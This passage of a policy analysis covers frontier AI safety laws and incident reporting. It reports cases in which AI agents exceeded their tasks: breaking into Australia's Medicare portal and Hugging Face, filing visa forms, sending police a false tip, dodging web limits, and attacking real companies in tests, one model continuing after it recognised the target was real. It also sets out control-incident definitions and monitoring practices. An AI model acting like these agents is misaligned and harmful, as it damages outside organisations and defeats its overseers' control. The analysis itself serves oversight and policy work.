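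Bonta may have a stronger case under a 2025 agreement, made when he allowed OpenAI to restructure as a for-profit company. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico article, the binding agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. If OpenAI broke those commitments, Bonta wouldn't need to prove death, injury or a billion dollars of damage.

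States without a frontier AI law have also acted. In a multistate letter to OpenAI on 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) complained that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was really isolated. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI had opposed both of Wiener's bills, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

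SB 53 may already do part of this, since it defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not anyone has released it. Counting a break-in as an incident even when nobody dies would be the more useful change.

OpenAI's definition is still too narrow. It would cover the Hugging Face incident but probably not the one at the German wiki, where the agents took no confidential information. It would also exclude the takeover of OpenAI's own software service on 5 July, because no outside company was involved. The state needed to hear about that takeover most, since it came before anyone else was harmed. A better rule would also require a short report when agents gain unauthorised control of the developer's own systems.

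### What New York adds

New York's RAISE Act has the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and she signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

The earlier bill went further than the final act. According to Lawfare, it would have required developers to put "appropriate" safeguards in place against unreasonable risks of disasters that kill more than 100 people or cost more than $1 billion. A court could then have judged whether the safeguards were appropriate. Under the final act, the state mainly checks whether a developer follows its own framework.

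| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, renewed every two years |
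| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No |

The 72-hour deadline will probably matter outside New York. A developer that operates in both New York and California has to prepare its first report within three days, so it has little reason to use the additional twelve days California allows. But because both states use the same definitions, an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face could fall below the reporting threshold in both.

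Registration gives New York a list of the companies it regulates and their owners, which California lacks. Large developers also pay a share of the cost of running the system. A company that fails to register or pay can owe $1,000 for each day of delay. The Department of Financial Services can also write detailed rules, so it could ask for more informative frameworks without a new law. New York had opened registration by November 2026, according to The Paypers.

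### What Illinois adds

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. California and New York don't require one, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Illinois also requires an anonymous reporting channel for employees, with monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors. California's SB 53 already requires all of these, although the law firm describes Illinois's channel as an advance on California's.

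A compulsory audit would fix one weakness of OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements with METR, which depend on the developers inviting it. However, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that auditors will compete to give developers the least trouble. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there is little established practice in auditing frontier models, and Illinois has no explicit power to write more detailed rules.

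Bullock calls the audit provisions well designed but mainly doubts that a state government can supervise them. Illinois could reduce the problem by amending the law to let the state approve auditors and limit how long one firm may work for the same developer. Without such a check, Osprey could replace a demanding auditor with a more lenient one every year.

### Can a state hold a company to its own framework?

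SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework, so breaking a once-voluntary promise can now lead to a fine. The first public complaint came about five weeks after the law took effect.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first that the company rated High for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had put safeguards against misuse in place, including monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities. The dispute is about safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work.

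The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required those extra safeguards for any model rated High for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had released this one without them. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work independently over long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the report published with the model. Its tests and experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy.

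OpenAI also admitted that it has no definitive test for that kind of autonomy and relies on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already outperformed competitors' models at completing tasks on its own. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the unclear rule before the release. This last argument is the strongest, because a company with a finished model to sell can always find an ambiguity, and a clarification published with that model is hard to distinguish from an excuse.

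The complaint produced no public ruling at the time. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the Midas Project couldn't itself sue under SB 53. The main legal question the complaint raised is who decides what an unclear framework means.

SB 53 excuses a false or misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, but has no such excuse for failing to comply with the framework. So if a court preferred the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading might excuse what it said about the model, but not necessarily the release.

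The attorney general could also ask whether OpenAI broke its framework's rule on halting development when it continued smaller training runs before releasing GPT-6 Astra.

The law also gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Bullock reports that xAI meets California's requirement with a "barebones" framework that describes its safety work only briefly and in general terms, which makes a violation hard to prove. OpenAI's more detailed framework gives an investigator much more to check, so a cautious lawyer might advise OpenAI to write less. New York's department could address this by setting minimum standards for what a framework says, but California would have to change its law to do the same.

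A company can also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. SB 53 requires the company to explain the change but not to get anyone's approval. The duty to comply therefore mostly affects companies that break a promise while it is still in their framework.

### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed defence of California's approach. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published it on 10 November. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too soon, but people may get hurt if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence for better rules. It relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and lets the government check their claims.

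Starting with disclosure makes sense because a legislature that had written detailed tests in 2024 would probably have chosen some that were useless by 2026. Another benefit is that a developer now has to explain publicly why it weakened a safeguard.

SB 53's weak point is verification. The law gives Cal OES summaries written by the companies and doesn't require developers to let Cal OES staff test a model. A developer's framework must discuss outside assessment, but the developer can meet that requirement while allowing little of it. The Hugging Face incident was the kind of evidence the law was meant to collect, but the state learned about it from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

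One of the report's writers has since taken a job at Anthropic, another at Cal OES, and a member of its advisory group at OpenAI. The report discloses these moves. Because it concerns these organisations, the moves are a reason to read its recommendations carefully, though not to dismiss them.

Some supporters of free markets like SB 53 because it does so little. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, makes that case in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Bailey and the Carnegie writers agree on more than one might expect, and both are closer to Newsom's position than to Wiener's original bill.

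Others object to each state regulating frontier AI separately. Patrick McLaughlin, an economist interviewed in the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), compares fifty sets of AI rules to the tolls that slowed shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono argues that a patchwork of state laws is costly, confusing and self-defeating.

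That concern is serious for AI law in general but weaker for these three acts. Their definitions and requirements are nearly identical, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, and the fuller duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Osprey could use most of the same documents in all three states. The cost would rise if a fourth state chose a different threshold or definition of an incident.

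The critics who want more regulation have the stronger argument, at least on incidents. Requiring a short confidential report when an AI agent breaks into someone else's computers would give California the evidence that the Carnegie writers want, without dictating how developers build or test their models. It would add little burden for a company that has to investigate the break-in anyway.

### Federal preemption

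Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption, and President Trump has pressed for this. His December 2025 Executive Order 14365 set out steps against "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws, including possible lawsuits. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court or Congress to agree. KPMG (2026) still described the future of some state laws as unclear in August 2026.

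The most detailed proposal in Congress is the draft Great American AI Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. For three years, it would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In return, it would create federal requirements for transparency, incident reports and independent audits, and let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for safety frameworks.

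Bullock considers this the best federal plan for frontier AI so far but thinks that, as written, it would do more harm than good. Courts might read the phrase about development broadly and strike down many state laws besides the three on frontier models. He would accept strong federal rules replacing just those three. That seems fair because the federal government has far more technical staff and could supervise auditors across the country, but it would not be fair if Congress blocked the state laws years before the federal rules were ready.

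The White House has reportedly considered other bargains, including a possible deal in which technology companies would support a package of online safety bills in return for some preemption. R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026) criticises that deal. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the day after a new White House order on advanced AI. OpenAI had earlier praised the matching state laws as "reverse federalism", a way for states to build a national standard from below. In October Londono was still urging Senator Maria Cantwell to ensure that her proposed federal framework replaced the state rules.

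No such law had passed by September 2026, when Mission Local noted that the country still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. In the meantime, developers have to prepare for the New York and Illinois laws. SB 53 offers a partial solution by allowing Cal OES to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own, if that standard is at least substantially equivalent and aims to detect, assess or reduce catastrophic risk. New York's law has a similar provision.

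## Telling those affected: late discoveries and the US federal guidance

The frontier AI laws in California and New York mainly require developers to inform the government. When an AI agent breaks into an organisation's computers or sends it false information, that organisation needs to know too, so that it can fix the flaw or delete the false record. In 2026, several organisations found out weeks or months late, mostly because the developer hadn't noticed what its model had done.

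### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, it broke into Services Australia's portal for Medicare statistics and took both public and non-public data.

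The fullest account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) gives the date as 18 June, as the prime minister did, probably because it was still 18 June in California.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after searching the records of "billions" of test and training runs. The size of that search helps explain why OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the break-in, but not why it then waited at least another 29 days, until 10 September, to tell Services Australia.

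OpenAI explained in its email that a model had found a way to give the server commands through the public website without a password. The model had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or other personal information, deleted anything or kept its access. The company offered to brief the agency's security staff.

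The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. in an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed it until the following afternoon, and staff did not confirm the flaw until 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard nine days after the email arrived. The government was responsible for some of the delay, but OpenAI had chosen a bad way to deliver the news. Emailing a tip inbox is adequate for reporting a possible flaw, but a developer whose own agent has already used the flaw to break in should phone the agency's head of security.

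*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable, described it in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure. It also reported that the agent might have compromised three other government systems. Albanese said the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information, according to *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026). The government has since set up a taskforce and plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

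### The visa applications and the police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several smaller episodes. Its models had exploited basic software flaws, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their web access. Anthropic didn't name the affected organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but the names of two became public anyway.

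One was the US State Department. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted it there. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the department on 8 October. A department official said that the department had processed none of them and that the model had not compromised the department's systems.

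The other was the Philadelphia police, who received a false tip about a homicide in July. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It left the name and contact details fields empty. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay, which they put at roughly two months.

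They were right to complain, because a police force can easily discard a false witness statement if it learns the same day that the statement is false, but two months later a detective may already have spent time on it. Anthropic judged that all these cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems accurate about what happened, but it's a less reliable guide to how serious the behaviour was, since a more convincing tip could have sent officers to an innocent person's home.

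Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). IANS reports a narrower change, a restriction on some types of internet access during testing.

### Three break-ins that Anthropic found by searching its records

Anthropic had started looking for this kind of behaviour in July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It searched 141,006 runs of its hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations.

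In each test, the model had to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that supplied the tests.

The three models behaved quite differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it continued.
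- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, including one at a security company, which the model then entered. Early on, the model had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

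Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told something false. That is a fair explanation of the third case, but it works less well for Opus 4.7, which kept going after it recognised that a system was real. Anthropic also conceded that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

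Anthropic found all three incidents by 24 July and sent notices on 27 July. The two organisations it had reached by the end of the month had not detected anything. They might never have learned of the break-ins if Anthropic hadn't searched its records, so the search was valuable even though it came late.

The first search also missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found it in August, in another set of tests with internet access, while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The company found no further cases as severe as the first four.

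| Event | Happened | Developer found it | Developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October |
| False police tip | July | Late September | Early October |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | April at the earliest | 24 July | 27 July; still trying to reach one on 30 July |
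| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September |

Anthropic sent its July notices within three days of finding the break-ins, while OpenAI took at least 29 days in the Medicare case. But in every row of the table, the developer could have saved more time by noticing the incident sooner than by sending notices faster. If Anthropic had caught the first visa application in May, it could have prevented the other 19.

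*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's new rules for hacking tests. Test environments have no internet access by default, and someone must verify this before every evaluation. Tests that need the internet require extra checks on whether staff can detect and stop a model that goes outside its task.

### What counts as a control incident

A week after Anthropic's October report, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on incidents like these. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the environments where developers test AI models.

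The guidance calls advanced AI "super intelligence", or SI, even if the system isn't cleverer than people. Pip, the invented chatbot, would count as an SI agent if Osprey connected it to a user's bank account. However, the guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident by three conditions:

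- One or more agents take significant actions.
- Nobody instructed those actions, neither the operator nor an attacker.
- The actions compromise rules, controls or security measures that the operator set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The rules can be implicit.

The second condition excludes attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. If hidden instructions on a web page make Pip forward a user's emails, the page's author is the main cause. The incident may still be serious, but Osprey would need a different fix.

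An event counts as a near-miss only if it created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. If Anthropic's model had opened the real visa form and stopped before submitting it, that would probably have been a near-miss. The faulty internet connection in Irregular's tests would probably also have been one before any model used it.

The agencies also distinguish control incidents, where the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or information is the target, though one event can be both.

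| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Yes. OpenAI asked for research, and the agent broke into a server | Yes, at Services Australia |
| Visa applications | Yes, if 20 false filings count as significant | Probably not. The form was public and the model compromised no system |
| False police tip | Very likely. The agencies list unauthorised communications with outsiders as an example | Probably not |
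| Anthropic's three break-ins | Probably | Yes, at the three organisations |

The last row is the hardest to decide. The attacks are better described as uninstructed, because nobody had told the models to attack real companies and the word "simulation" set an implicit limit. The agencies also mention agents that exploit a mistake in how people set up a system, which is close to what happened here. But Anthropic could argue that the attacks were instructed, because it had told its models to attack something and hadn't limited where they could look.

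"Significant" will cause more arguments, because the agencies have left a severity scale for future work. A developer that ignored every case that might seem trivial, such as one incomplete visa application, would have ignored the first of the 20.

In a press release on 20 October, NSA (2026) described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts". The formal definition also covers incidents that affect nobody outside the developer, such as the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal software service before the attack on Hugging Face. Developers should follow the formal definition because it would give them earlier warning.

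### The ten practices

| Stage | Practices | How Osprey might apply them |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Give agents only the access a task needs, tell them its limits, and practise stopping them |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Test and protect the monitors | Watch what agents do and check that the monitoring works |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence; 6. Shut down unwanted activity | Keep records that agents can't alter, work out what happened, and stop the agents |
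| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before restarting | Repair the environment and test it before running agents again |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with those affected; 9. Notify the government; 10. Share information publicly | Tell Greenway, the pharmacy chain, and the authorities, then publish the lessons |

Much of this is ordinary computer security, but some of the advice is more unusual because agents can look for weaknesses by themselves. Developers should design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes, and should limit communication between agents to channels meant for it. They should also tell agents clearly what is out of bounds. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were part of the exercise.

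The second practice includes a channel through which outsiders can report trouble. It also calls for severity criteria, drills and work with independent auditors.

The seventh practice would have helped OpenAI in July, when agents escaped again soon after it restarted its hacking tests. The eighth is the practice OpenAI handled worst in Australia.

The guidance is voluntary, so an organisation that learns of an incident late can't use it to demand anything. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims exposed. An agency that buys AI services could reduce this problem by writing the eighth practice into its contracts, but that wouldn't help an organisation like the Philadelphia police if it had no contract with the developer whose model contacted it.

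### What US law already requires

The United States has no general law requiring developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. But several older laws apply to some incidents (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

**Securities rules** require a company with publicly traded shares to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Suppose Osprey is publicly traded, discovers a breach on Tuesday 8 September and decides on Monday 14 September that it is material. It must disclose the breach by Friday 18 September, ten days after discovering it. The disclosure covers the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business.

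The rule is for investors, so a break-in that would be a disaster for a small clinic might not be material to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It also covers threats to the company's own systems and data, so it is a poor fit for attacks by the company's agents on somebody else. Anthropic filed in October for a stock market listing, but the rule would probably not have required it to disclose the visa applications or the police tip.

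**Data breach laws** in all 50 states require companies to tell affected people, and sometimes regulators, when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. The details vary by state, and separate federal rules cover industries such as healthcare and finance. If the database that Opus 4.7 reached contained such information, the company that owned it might have had to notify its customers, but it couldn't do so until Anthropic told it about the break-in.

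**Consumer protection law** lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against unfair or deceptive practices, including misleading claims about safety. But it sets no deadline for companies to tell victims, and a company that makes few safety claims faces less risk of FTC action.

The Justice Department could also use fraud and computer crime laws by arguing that a developer knowingly or recklessly allowed its system to commit a crime. Such a case would depend largely on what the staff knew, as in the Californian suit over Hugging Face.

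None of these laws clearly required Anthropic to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip. The tip exposed no personal data, affected no investors and deceived no customers. Merken and Scarcella describe this as a general legal gap for alarming behaviour that a company finds during testing.

### The White House demand and the bills in Congress

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded to Anthropic's October disclosures by telling all AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. It said the process "is not optional" and told Anthropic to offer help to the organisations and any people it had harmed.

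Curi and colleagues point out that the task force didn't explain how it would enforce this or what the penalties would be. The full statement mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, but no statute. A company that ignored the guidance would certainly displease the government, and one of the task force's leaders is the chairman of the FTC. But it is unclear what a court could fine the company for.

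The demand also doesn't define "incident" or "immediately". Hoefer reports that the task force later asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. NIST, the NSA and CISA published their guidance the next day, so within about a week the government had issued both a compulsory demand and detailed voluntary guidance. Combining the two would be an obvious improvement, because the demand lacks details.

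The task force wanted full public transparency, while Anthropic withheld the names of those affected. Withholding a name is reasonable until the organisation has repaired its systems. After that, the organisation should decide whether to be named, and the developer can still publish the dates and what its model did.

Only Congress can give the demand firm legal force nationwide. One bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, including attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. Another proposal in the Senate would impose a duty of care, requiring companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand evidence that they had done so.

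The first bill addresses notice more directly, but it would help the Philadelphia police only if someone passed the report on to them. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, testimony to two House subcommittees, Leiserson (2026) drew on three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage to urge Congress to strengthen the country's institutions.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara on 18 September, before Anthropic had discovered the visa applications. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, companies and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It recommends that lawmakers:

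1. **Include near-misses.** A developer would have to report a faulty test environment even if no agent had got out of it.
2. **Cover training, testing and internal use.** The Medicare agent was an internal one, and the break-ins at the three companies happened during tests.
3. **Require independent investigations of serious cases.** METR's review of the Hugging Face incident depended on OpenAI's invitation and left out the company's own response.
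4. **Make it easier to tell whose agent did something.** Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it before it knew whose they were.
5. **Specify which records developers must keep.** OpenAI and Anthropic could find old incidents only because they had saved records of their agents' work.
6. **Try out safe harbours.** These would give developers some legal protection in return for candid, early reports.
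7. **Follow up.** Developers would have to plan repairs, authorities would check that they made them, and other developers would learn the lessons.

The second recommendation would make the biggest difference to the cases here, because a reporting law that applies only once a model goes on sale would not cover most of them. It would also settle whether the EU AI Act covers unreleased models.

A duty to report near-misses could create a lot of paperwork. Agents constantly meet obstacles, and if Osprey had to report every blocked attempt to open a web page, officials would soon stop reading the reports. A workable law would limit the duty to near-misses in which a control failed.

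The fourth is important for victims but technically difficult. A developer could keep a list of the internet addresses its agents use and answer promptly when an outsider asks about one. This would identify agents running on the developer's own computers, but not an agent that had moved to somebody else's server or was hiding its origin.

### Would a safe harbour work?

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequence if the company meets certain conditions. Suppose Osprey discovers that one of its agents entered a hospital's network, and that an engineer had seen a warning and ignored it. Other developers would learn a lot from an honest account of why the engineer ignored it. But the hospital's lawyers could read that account to a jury, so Osprey's lawyers would probably advise leaving it out.

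Legal protection for the report could deprive the hospital of its best evidence, even though the hospital did nothing wrong. A law that kept only the report out of court would still be fair, because the hospital could demand Osprey's records, question the engineer under oath and claim compensation. Protecting Osprey from being sued at all would be unfair, because the hospital would have to bear its losses so that others could learn.

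American aviation has used a limited form of this for decades. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a NASA database can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

A safe harbour could require a developer to tell those affected within 72 hours of discovery. Anthropic's notices of 27 July would qualify, since it had identified the break-ins on 24 July. OpenAI's email to Services Australia would miss the deadline by at least 26 days. The safe harbour would therefore reward the right behaviour in these two cases, as long as it also required the company to be candid.

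A safe harbour would do much less about slow discovery, which caused most of the delay. A developer that never searches its records has nothing to report and doesn't need protection. A safe harbour could even slow discovery further if companies treated it as a substitute for monitoring. Lawmakers should make the protection conditional on adequate monitoring and on keeping the records that GovAI's fifth recommendation covers.

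Near-misses are the best place to start a pilot. Nobody has suffered a loss, so keeping companies' reports out of court deprives no victim of evidence, and the reports could still reveal the faults that lead to break-ins. The White House task force probably can't set this up by itself, because that protection generally requires legislation.
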